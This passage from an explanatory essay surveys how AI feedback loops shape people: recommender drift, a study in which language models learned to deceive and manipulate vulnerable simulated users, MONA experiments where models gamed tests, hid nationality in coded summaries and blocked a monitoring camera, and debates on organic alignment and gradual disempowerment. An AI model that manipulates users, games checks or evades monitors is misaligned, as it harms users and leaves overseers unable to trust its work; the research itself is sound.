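In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so an early, less accurate version could pass a check that a later one would fail. The researchers had built drift into the simulation and found that population-based training increased it.

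Their remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought cooperation close to its original level in the game, but it didn't work in the news service. If the company runs ten versions of the weekly assistant for a month and keeps the one with the best ratings in the last week, it selects for versions that changed their users' tastes, even if it trained every version on immediate ratings alone.

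### Targeted manipulation

A language model can also learn to exploit people within a single conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models in four settings. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones.

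| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful impulse | To encourage the impulse |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and having a good time | To leave out the risks |
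| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The model had already been safety-trained, and at the start it almost never behaved this way except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed it too.

Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they made up their own minds. Even when 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful impulses in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. Leaving the users' gullibility out of the descriptions didn't prevent this.

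Averages hide such behaviour well. If a model harms every user in that 2 per cent and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones. Standard tests can be worse than a random sample, because none of their questions come from the vulnerable users. Even when every user in training was exploitable, the models often scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, and when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the difference disappeared.

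The safeguards the researchers tried had mixed results. Adding conversations from two safety datasets, up to 75 per cent of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have been more confident in a model that was still harmful. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filtered model stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from making them, which is harder to detect. In the therapy setting, the model learned to be harmful from borderline conversations the filter let through.

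When asked to reason before replying, the models usually justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, but they often also wrote about manipulating the user for that purpose. A reviewer reading this reasoning would therefore have caught some cases.

These users were all simulated, and the researchers chose what would please them, so the study can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. The closest evidence from real people is more recent but covers milder harms. When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, it mentioned a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings also served real customers poorly, and Meta's chat characters learned partly from real users' reactions. None of these cases included a test of whether the model treated vulnerable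 users differently. A company could test this by comparing replies to the same request from users with different histories.

### Whose preferences should count?

To forbid harmful influence, a designer has to say which influence is harmful, and this is difficult if the influence also changes the person's opinion of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including her beliefs and tastes. The learner's actions can change θ, so the same event can be good according to one of a person's reward functions and bad according to another.

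In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy content. He would now value this at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who values each further item at +100. Suppose the recommender shows him three items, and showing him nothing is worth 0.

| Whose preferences count | Value of the three items |
|---|---|
| Bob's before any influence | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
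| Bob's afterwards | 300 |
| Those Bob would have had without the recommender | −300 |

If a learner is judged by the preferences a person had before it influenced him, it gains nothing by changing them. This approach also respects deliberate commitments, as when Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But it can trap people in their old preferences, and it doesn't rule out influence. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the recommender first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content and will try to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A learner that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

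People often judge better once they know how things turned out, which is the argument both for counting the preferences they have afterwards and for hindsight ratings. However, counting later preferences gives the learner the most freedom to manipulate, because it can produce the preferences by which it will be judged. A single item is enough to make Bob's conversion look worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF resembles this option, since people compare replies after reading them and a reply may have persuaded the reader.

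Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment is appealing because it lets the person living through it decide. But over three or more items, the converted Bob's gains outweigh the original Bob's objection. Shortening the period over which the learner adds up reward would remove the incentive to convert him but can create another. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a learner that counts only today's reward will choose it, while one that also counts later reward may not.

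Another option is to judge the learner by what the person would have wanted if it had left her alone. People change even without the learner's influence, and this standard allows for that without rewarding the learner for steering them. Derek is a counterexample here too, because without any influence he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The standard also gives the learner no credit for improving someone's outlook, even though people want a good teacher or therapist to do that.

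Carroll and colleagues also propose acting only when the person would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. This is the safest rule, but it permits no action in Bob's case and many others. They conclude that there may be no neat solution, and that designers will have to choose between being too cautious and making contestable judgements about what influence is acceptable.

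A person's later preferences are the worst ones to train on alone, because the learner has the most control over them. A workable compromise is to require the person's approval both before and after any lasting change. A user who asks to learn a plainer style and is glad of it six months later meets this requirement. Bob's case fails because he would refuse at the start, and Derek's fails because he would object at the end. The requirement will sometimes block a change that a reluctant person would have come to value, but that seems a smaller loss than letting a learner change people so that they approve of what it did.

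### Scoring actions as if preferences had not moved

A designer who can't say which preferences are good may still be able to stop the learner from gaining by changing them. Path-specific objectives do this by removing one line of the diagram from the learner's score. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, the designer first marks part of the world, such as a user's tastes, as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The designer then picks a harmless default behaviour and estimates how the delicate part would develop under it. Training scores every action as if the delicate part had developed that way, regardless of the action's actual effect on it.

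After the ornate draft, training would score the later drafts by the user's original taste for plain prose. They would earn 0.5 each instead of 0.9, for a total of 2.0, which is less than the 2.8 the plain drafts would earn.

In a small demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, training scores the short path as though the person were still in the way, and the agent takes the long path. It gives up nine tenths of the available reward, as the designer intended. An agent that made random moves a tenth of the time averaged 1.43, because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path. The objective removes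 the incentive to push the person, but it does not make the agent avoid pushing them or help them out of the river.

The researchers also tried the method on a version of Krueger and colleagues' news service. It slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. Nobody knows how stable a person's tastes or writing skills are under daily use of an assistant.

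The designer needs to know what would have happened under the default, which is hard in practice. Experiments alone can establish this only for effects within a single step, so for effects over more steps the designer has to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. A rough substitute is to treat the user's initial preferences as fixed, which works only if they would not have changed much anyway.

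### Penalising the shift

Another approach is to predict how a new system would change people and charge it for the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on past users' choices to infer their preferences and how these evolve. They use it to simulate users of a new recommender before anyone deploys it, and compare the result with a "safe" shift, such as the one users would undergo if the recommender picked items at random. The size of the unwanted shift is

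D = Σ (engagement under the preferences the system induced − engagement under the safe preferences),

where both terms refer to the items that users chose under the new system. In the example of the ornate drafts, the user values each of the last three at 0.9 but would naturally have valued them at 0.5, so D is 1.2. Subtracting this from the ornate total of 3.2 leaves 2.0, the same as the path-specific score. With this measure, subtracting D once always leaves the engagement that the chosen items would have had under the safe preferences. If the designer subtracts only half of D, half of the incentive remains. If the designer subtracts twice D, the learner gains by making people like its items less than they naturally would.

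Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that maximised only the next click did the same more weakly. On the researchers' measure, which also counts unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. When it was known exactly how users' preferences changed, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30 per cent. This overstates what users lost, because some of the lost engagement came from manipulation.

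The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it will count some good changes as bad. A user who learns from the assistant that exaggeration puts employers off has moved away from her natural path, so the company would have to add that change to its list of safe shifts. Random recommendations are also a doubtful model of life without a recommender, since people don't choose what to read at random.

### Short steps, scored with foresight

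In longer tasks, a learner can use an early step to weaken the check on a later one. Suppose the assistant first summarises the user's CV, and the company then checks each letter for claims that the summary doesn't support. An assistant that is rewarded for the finished letter could invent a qualification in the summary, then include it in the letter without failing the check.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy for such cases. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

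reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps.

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

reward for this step + approval for this step.

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the step to be, without seeing its results. The assistant would then gain from an inflated summary only if the overseer thought the summary itself was good. The assistant can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

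The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first two, both methods received the same rewards for the same steps, and the learner was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Setting | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them | To write more useful tests and better code |
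| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hint at the nationality through the summary's tone | To decide without the nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in a grid world, watched by a camera that ends the game | To block the camera with a box, then push in both boxes | To push in one box |

In the programming task, ordinary training scored higher on the model's own tests, but MONA scored higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers biased the loan data so that nationality always predicted the recorded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. MONA scored lower than ordinary training but reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance collapsed and MONA's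 stayed the same. In the grid world, the MONA agent gave up the reward for the second box, a reward the designers had never wanted it to collect.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the loan summaries, but this penalty may not be why the ordinary model hinted at nationality instead. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used hints. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce coded messages, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

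The approval has to stay independent of results. In one variation, the researchers judged each summary by passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and scoring the decision. The learner soon put the nationality back into the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to it. This requirement conflicts with the advice to collect ratings after the outcome is known. Waiting is safer when the outcome is a fact that the learner can't influence, such as a television's resolution, but rating in advance is safer when earlier steps can influence the later judgement.

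MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still flatter a user in one reply, or write a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. MONA would therefore not have prevented most of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, because the conversations in that study lasted only one or two turns. Each step also has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and a very capable system might do serious harm in a step that looks small.

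How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it loses nothing if the overseer has perfect foresight, and that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each new position, the learner does at least as well as that expert. It will probably miss good strategies that no overseer can recognise in advance. Their example is a move that experts first took for a blunder, the 37th in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. In the grid world, when the approval was inaccurate, the learner had to look several steps ahead to finish the task, but looking too far ahead brought back the cheating.

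In January 2025 the researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first. Their evidence also comes from small tasks designed to invite cheating. In another setting, two agents bid in auctions, but ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

### Closing the routes in the weekly assistant

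The company can close some of these routes without new algorithms. It should send the rating request itself, with fixed wording, and prevent the assistant from writing to the records. In training, it should score each draft using only judgements of that draft. When it compares whole versions, it should test each one on new users, whose tastes haven't been shaped by earlier versions.

The delayed comparisons need a similar precaution. After four weeks with the assistant, a user may prefer its draft because she has become used to its style. The company can check for this by showing some of the same pairs, with the same facts, to people who have never used the assistant. If regular users prefer the assistant's style much more strongly than newcomers do, the assistant has probably changed their taste, but people who already liked the style may also have been more likely to stay. The company could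 separate the two explanations by randomly assigning some new users to start a month later, though it would lose a month's subscriptions from that group.

For tasks with several steps, the company should have a reviewer check the CV summary against the original and approve it before the assistant writes the letter. It should train the assistant's summarizing on that approval alone. Letters may then get slightly lower ratings, because some users will want them to include qualifications they don't have.

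## Making each side depend on the other's success

The precautions described so far stop the weekly assistant from earning reward by changing its users or their ratings. But the company has to choose to keep these precautions, and it might drop them if doing so made more money. Good treatment is more likely to last if the company would lose by treating people badly.

### When cooperation pays

The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two partners separately choose to cooperate or defect, where defecting means taking advantage of the other. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both defect, each earns 1. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

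Repetition can change this, because a partner can retaliate. Suppose that each partner responds to any defection by never cooperating again, and that after every round there is a chance δ of another. The expected totals are then

cooperate throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The 1 in the denominator is what each partner earns per round once cooperation has ended. As that payoff rises, the threat of retaliation weakens.

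| Earnings per round after a break | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Average length of the game at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 rounds |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 3 or more | None | – |

At 3, a break costs nothing, so a partner might as well take the extra 2 points from defecting.

Each partner has its own threshold. If a user would earn 1 without the company but the company would earn 2.5 without her, cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.8, and her need for the company doesn't lower that figure. Her need can even weaken her threat to leave. If the student who can no longer write alone would earn −1 without the assistant, she would do better to put up with exploitation and earn 0, so the company can expect her to stay whatever it does.

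A partner also has to notice the harm before it can retaliate. If it notices each defection with probability q, and acting alone earns 1, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 0.5 when users notice every harmful draft and 0.91 when they notice one in ten.

If retaliation is permanent, one honest mistake ends the partnership. Partners who retaliate for two rounds and then resume cooperating can still sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.62. But no value of δ guarantees that cooperation will begin, because two partners who each expect the other to defect will both defect. Cooperation also breaks down if they know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

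### How soybeans punish cheats

Soybeans can't plan, yet they maintain a partnership with bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules (small lumps) on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with energy. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that put all its energy into its own growth would still benefit from the nitrogen that the others provided. Without some check, such cheats might take over.

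Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether legumes stop rhizobia from benefiting without supplying nitrogen. They took a normally helpful strain and replaced the air around it with argon and oxygen, leaving the bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, half of a plant's root system, and single nodules. At all three scales, the bacteria deprived of nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of the others. Both groups were the same strain, so a genetic difference can't explain the result. The plants seemed to supply less oxygen to the unproductive nodules, which the researchers suggested as a possible mechanism.

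A penalty of that size would outweigh a moderate advantage from cheating. If a strain could leave 25 per cent more offspring by fixing no nitrogen, the penalty would reduce its total to 1.25 × 0.5, or about 63 per cent of a nitrogen-fixing strain's. But the plant has to penalise only the nodules that fail to fix nitrogen. If it cut back all its nodules equally, cheats would keep their advantage.

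Users of the weekly assistant can't be so precise. A subscriber who cancels because of one invented qualification gives up the good drafts along with the bad one, and most people won't cancel over it. The company could instead promise a refund for every letter in which the assistant invented a claim. Suppose inventing claims earns the company an extra $2 per letter, because the letters look more impressive, and users catch one case in ten. The refund then has to exceed $20 to make inventing claims unprofitable.

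### When the players change the game

A partnership can also use up something that neither partner owns, such as employers' willingness to believe cover letters. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) modelled this in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, where people's strategies change a shared resource and the state of the resource changes which strategy works best.

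Let x be the share of people who cooperate, and let n be the state of the resource, from 0 when it is exhausted to 1 when it is full. In the simplest version, a full resource gives the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while an exhausted one reverses them so that cooperating earns more. Strategies that earn more spread. With the payoffs above, and if each cooperator restores twice as much as each defector uses up, the equations are

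dx/dt = k · x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1),

where k sets how quickly people change their strategies. Cooperation grows whenever the resource is less than half full, and the resource grows whenever more than a third of people cooperate.

For the letters, n could stand for employers' trust and x for the share of applicants who are honest. While employers trust letters, exaggeration wins interviews, so more applicants exaggerate and trust falls. Once employers check every claim, exaggeration leads to rejection, so honesty spreads, trust recovers and the cycle repeats. With k at 1, if trust peaks at 90 per cent, it later falls to 10 per cent, while the honest share swings between about 5 and 82 per cent. The swings stay the same size. A company that surveyed employers only while trust was rising would wrongly conclude that the problem had solved itself.

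Other payoffs can lead to a collapse with no recovery. Weitz and colleagues found that avoiding this requires rewarding cooperation when the resource is exhausted and everyone else is defecting. Likewise, an honest applicant needs some advantage even when employers believe nobody. The weekly assistant could provide one by attaching evidence to each important claim, such as a certificate or a former manager's contact details.

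### Organic alignment

Softmax, an AI research lab founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, wants to make mutual dependence the basis of AI alignment. Its *Align to flourish* (April 2025) starts from the claim that individuals are aligned when they share fundamental goals. Organic alignment occurs when the members of an interdependent group take on the overarching goal of helping the whole group develop healthily and flourish.

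The main example is the body. A liver cell and a muscle cell do very different things, but both serve the organism, whose goals are more than the sum of its cells' goals. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, families, guilds and nations.

Partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate because defecting would reduce their later earnings, and they stop cooperating when it no longer would. An agent that had adopted the group's goal as its own would still have a reason to cooperate then. The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart because they behave identically as long as defecting would reduce their later earnings.

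Softmax contrasts its approach, organic alignment, with hierarchical alignment, in which someone controls an AI through rules or commands. It argues that control stops working when the person or rule at the top is wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the subordinate becomes smarter. Control would then work best on weak systems, where people need it least. Under organic alignment, a smarter agent should be better at figuring out how to fit in with the others.

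This is partly right, since a very capable system will be very effective at carrying out a mistaken rule that its developer enforces. But an assistance game also lets a learner go beyond its instructions, and it keeps a person with the authority to stop the learner. A group that has settled on a bad shared goal may have nobody with that authority. Intelligence also doesn't determine whether an agent fits in or only appears to, because a smarter agent is better at both.

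Evolution often uses organic alignment, but this is no evidence that designed control works less well, because evolution has no designer who could write rules for cells in advance. Among humans, Stalin and Mao rose through organisations whose members depended on one another.

### Continual realignment

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) develops Softmax's position from a poll that spread on social media. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Red is the safe choice for any one person, and if everyone chooses it, nobody dies.

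Agarwal argues for blue because it tolerates mistakes. If a hundred people have a custom of pressing blue and ten of them press red, nobody dies. If the custom is red and ten press blue, those ten die. The worst results come from groups whose members can't predict what the others will press, such as one that splits 49 blue to 51 red and loses 49 people. The right choice therefore depends on what others will do, so proving that red is individually safe doesn't settle which button to press.

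In an informal comparison, language models tended to choose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length. Agarwal suggests that training on mathematics and programming teaches models to reduce a problem to its formal structure and solve it for one player. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal because Agarwal doesn't report the number of trials and acknowledges that small changes in wording alter the answers.

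The proposed remedy is to train models in social settings where they have to bargain, build a reputation, form coalitions and repair trust. Agarwal calls this reinforcement learning from social evolution and compares it with how models learned to program. They learned some programming by reading code, but became much better at it when developers trained them on tasks where they could run the code and test whether it worked. Social skill might likewise require practice with partners who react. The comparison is imperfect because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while somebody has to decide what counts as good cooperation.

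Agarwal also argues that alignment can't be achieved once and for all, because people and institutions keep changing what they value. A marriage would fail if both partners kept only to their vows as they understood them on the first day. An aligned AI would have to remain open to correction from a changing network of people, institutions, norms and later AI systems, which requires more than obeying its current user.

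This avoids the trap that kept Derek writing poetry, but a system that followed every change in people's values would also follow the changes it had caused. Agarwal acknowledges that AI systems increasingly take part in this process but offers no test for telling which changes they caused. One way to start would be to require approval both before and after a lasting change.

### What Softmax has tested

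Softmax plans to begin with simple simulated worlds. Small groups of agents would learn to align with each other, then act together as larger agents, which would learn to align at a larger scale. Humans would join last, once the agents are complex enough.

There is little published evidence for the plan. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, an essay by a researcher Softmax has funded, describes simulations in which agents tend to discover stable roles that support the group. It gives no measurements and no comparison with agents trained another way. None of the eight entries in *Writing*, Softmax's list of its essays and research, appears to report an experiment. The latest two are October 2026 essays by Bloomin and Shear, one on where trust in AI systems comes from and the other on the main approaches to alignment.

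The lab has published games and tools instead. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a way to measure how good a teammate an agent is. In its first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents called Cogs gather resources on an asteroid and defend their colony against a swarm of machines. They can communicate only by moving and by showing a few symbols, and each team receives a single score. Drawing teams at random from a population of agents can show which agents improve the teams they join.

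Suppose one agent collects 10 units but gets in its partner's way, so the partner collects 4 fewer, while another agent collects 6 and helps its partner collect 3 more. The first adds 6 to an average team's total and the second adds 9, although the first looks better on its own. The amount an agent adds to its team's total is a sensible measure of teamwork, but it doesn't show that the agent cares about its team, because an agent gets the same score whether it cooperates out of care or because it has calculated that cooperating benefits it.

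Softmax said it would later add human participants and games in which agents must develop shared goals instead of receiving them. It has since moved to a broader platform called Coworld, and the PyPI page for *cogames*, the software package that ran the benchmark, now contains only a notice that the package has been retired. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes how people on the new platform work with coding agents to build players and enter them in leagues. People therefore take part mainly as coaches, but Softmax has published no experiment on whether its agents become better aligned with humans.

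In August 2026, Softmax's *Observatory* listed 44 games and showed no standings. Some are cooperative, such as a platform game in which players stand on each other to reach a flag, but many have a single winner. In one called *Zero Sum*, 16 agents fight in teams of two, and the last surviving pair must then fight each other. In theory, a known last round like this rewards an agent for planning its betrayal from the start. Even the team games reward cooperation within a team against outsiders, and people will want to know whether the agents would treat them as teammates or outsiders.

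Other research suggests that social environments alone won't make agents cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting against the common interest. The models began with cooperative tendencies, but standard reinforcement learning made them opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, a training method in which each agent accounts for how the others are learning. An agent trained this way can learn that exploiting a partner now teaches the partner to defect later. For Softmax to produce good partners, its training method will probably matter as much as its games.

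### Do maximisers outcompete cooperators?

An obvious objection to organic alignment is that agents who care for others will lose to agents who don't. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed this in a conversation published in October 2025 with plex, a pseudonymous person who has worked in AI safety for a decade. Tang had just met Shear and Bloomin, and defended a version of their idea based on symbiogenesis, the process by which separate organisms merge into a new one.

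Both accepted that an agent that maximises beats one that settles for enough, if nothing else intervenes. plex argued that powerful AI systems that used fewer resources to look after humans would gradually outgrow those that used more. A rule that every system must support some number of people would lead systems to meet that requirement with as few resources as possible.

Suppose systems that care for people hold 99 per cent of all resources and grow by 8 per cent a year, while the remaining systems hold 1 per cent and grow by 10 per cent. The second group catches up after about 250 years. If both groups grew ten times as fast, it would take about 44 years. The first group can prevent this by fining the second more than the 2 percentage points of extra growth it gains each year. But if the first group detects only a tenth of offenders in any year, the fine has to be more than 20 points.

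plex and Tang agreed on this point too. plex thought a good outcome required a unified system at the top that punishes defectors, and Tang accepted that a community unable to punish an aggressive newcomer would lose to it. They disagreed about whether people can build such a system in time and keep it working. Tang hoped to start with today's AI, strengthen communities that can defend themselves, and then give each one a local AI steward that cares only about that community. plex doubted that a powerful steward would keep to its bounds, because becoming more capable and more influential would help it with almost any task.

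Tang cited Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, as a precedent. Tang argued that if everyone knew bounded AI was safer and also profitable, investors would come to see unbounded AI as irresponsible. plex replied that manufacturers had reasonably good replacements for Freon, and that nobody has ever held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI. Tang answered that the replacements were not ready when governments agreed to the phase-out, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them.

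Tang seems right about the order of events, but Freon had another advantage that AI lacks, because cheating on the ban leaves traces in the air. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports probable new production of a banned gas, detected from atmospheric measurements alone. plex pointed out that with AI, a move towards unbounded optimisation is much easier to conceal than to detect. In the repeated game, that means a low q and a high threshold.

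plex still expects that a stable future with powerful AI will need a theory of alignment that works at any level of capability. But plex also called Tang's work on coordination one of the most useful approaches anyone has taken, because it might help people find such a theory or agree to stop.

### Cancers and parasites

A group can also fail from within. Cancer begins when a cell stops serving the body and multiplies for itself, and Agarwal lists it among the failures of natural cooperation, along with arms races, slavery and factory farming. Agarwal adds that AI agents might learn to defect and hide their motives faster than people did, and settle into group habits that are hard to change.

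Shear has acknowledged the risk. He compares failures of organic alignment to cancers and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. Each agent has to keep realigning itself and may make a mistake at any step, so the group also needs something like an immune system. He regards an AI that tries to take over everything as already cancerous.

His comparison suggests trading rare, large failures for frequent, small ones, which would be a good trade if the immune system worked. But a single rogue cell starts out weak and takes a long time to become dangerous, whereas a rogue AI might copy itself quickly or find an attack nobody can defend against. Softmax's approach therefore depends on defenders staying ahead of attackers, which shared goals and interdependence don't ensure.

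Another weakness is that the process is local. Tang suggested that ethical problems are easy to solve within a small community, and that communities can then settle their differences one level up. But plex worried that every local step might look good while the whole system drifted towards something terrible, much as Ashby's thermostat could be unstable even though each link looked sound.

The objection that AIs may come to see humans as parasites is harder to answer, because interdependence protects people only while AI systems need them. A soybean plant supports bacteria that provide nitrogen and withdraws support from those that don't. In an economy run by AI, people might no longer contribute, and the mechanism that keeps partners contributing would then work against them.

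Tang's model of symbiosis was the mitochondrion, a part of the cell that descends from free-living bacteria. In this model, the larger agent absorbs the smaller one and then represents its interests. But a human mitochondrion now has only 37 genes of its own and can't survive outside a cell. plex predicted that humans might similarly remain alive but have no influence, because larger agents that dropped human input from their decisions would outcompete those that kept it. Tang replied that the aim was to make people better at combining their wishes without averaging them away, an idea called coherent blended volition that Tang took from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. AI would then act more like a team's coach than its master. This reply describes a good outcome but doesn't explain what would stop AI from replacing people.

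Softmax's best reply would be that a shared goal is stronger than an exchange, since families care for infants and the very old without asking what they contribute. But the goal Softmax names is the flourishing of the group, which can come at a member's expense, just as a healthy body kills billions of its own cells every day. People would be safer if the shared goal included each person's welfare separately, and if they kept enough power to object when it didn't.

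### When economies and states stop needing people

The same worry applies to existing institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, buying and protesting. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content.

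As AI takes over this work, the need weakens, and so does deliberate control. A strike has little effect on a factory that employs nobody, and consumers without wages have little say in what companies produce. If a state gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike threatens most of its budget. If taxes on automated firms later provide 90 per cent, the same strike threatens at most a tenth. In the repeated game, the state's earnings from going it alone have risen towards 3.

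Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce each other. Companies with fewer human workers can use their wealth to push for laws that favour further automation, and AI-made culture can make these changes seem normal. This can happen without an AI seizing power or any single decision looking dangerous, because each company or ministry hands over a little more work when its rivals do. The researchers think the result could be permanent, and they recommend tracking how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence in key roles and strengthening people's control over institutions.

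plex described the process as water flowing downhill and thought it might take only a few years. Tang suggested public dashboards that show what people want and how far institutions have moved away from it, for instance by measuring polarisation minute by minute. plex expected these to help only until Goodhart's law caught up with them, as more capable systems learned to satisfy the indicators without serving people.

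Some critics doubt that the process would get far if each AI reliably did what its user wanted. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this objection when the paper appeared. People could ask their AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to act for them in markets and politics, so they would know about the problem and be able to resist it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit describes many such answers as a shell game. People who worry about the economy assume the state will redistribute the gains, and people who worry about the state assume voters or culture will restrain it. Each answer relies on another institution that is also losing its need for people.

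Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who own shares or have a secure vote, because a good adviser would help them use what they have. It is weaker for someone whose only leverage was her labour, because an adviser who knows a strike will fail can't make it succeed. Economists might say that people can always earn something by doing the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest. That holds while computing power is scarce, but the wage may be too low to live on.

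Governments can keep supporting people whose work they don't need. Most rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work. Pensioners vote, have legal claims to their pensions, and live among workers who expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, that last support would disappear, but the votes and legal claims might survive. Oil money has freed some governments from answering to their voters, but not Norway's, which was already a stable democracy when it found large reserves in 1969. If AI follows the same pattern, the outcome will depend on how secure people's votes, property and legal rights are before institutions stop needing their work. People will find it much easier to strengthen those protections while they can still strike effectively.

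## Testing the loop before and after release

A loop can go wrong even when each of its parts passes its own test. For example, developers usually check a reward model by how often it picks the better of two replies. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this accuracy may not reflect how well the reward model works when it is used to select answers or train a learner. Testing an assistant one reply at a time has a similar weakness, because users talk to it for many turns and the company then retrains it on their reactions.

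### What a single reply can't reveal

Suppose the weekly assistant has a 2 per cent chance of adding an invented claim each time it revises a letter. A test of single replies would find invented claims in about two of every hundred, which the company might accept. But a user who asks for twenty revisions has about a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one invented claim.

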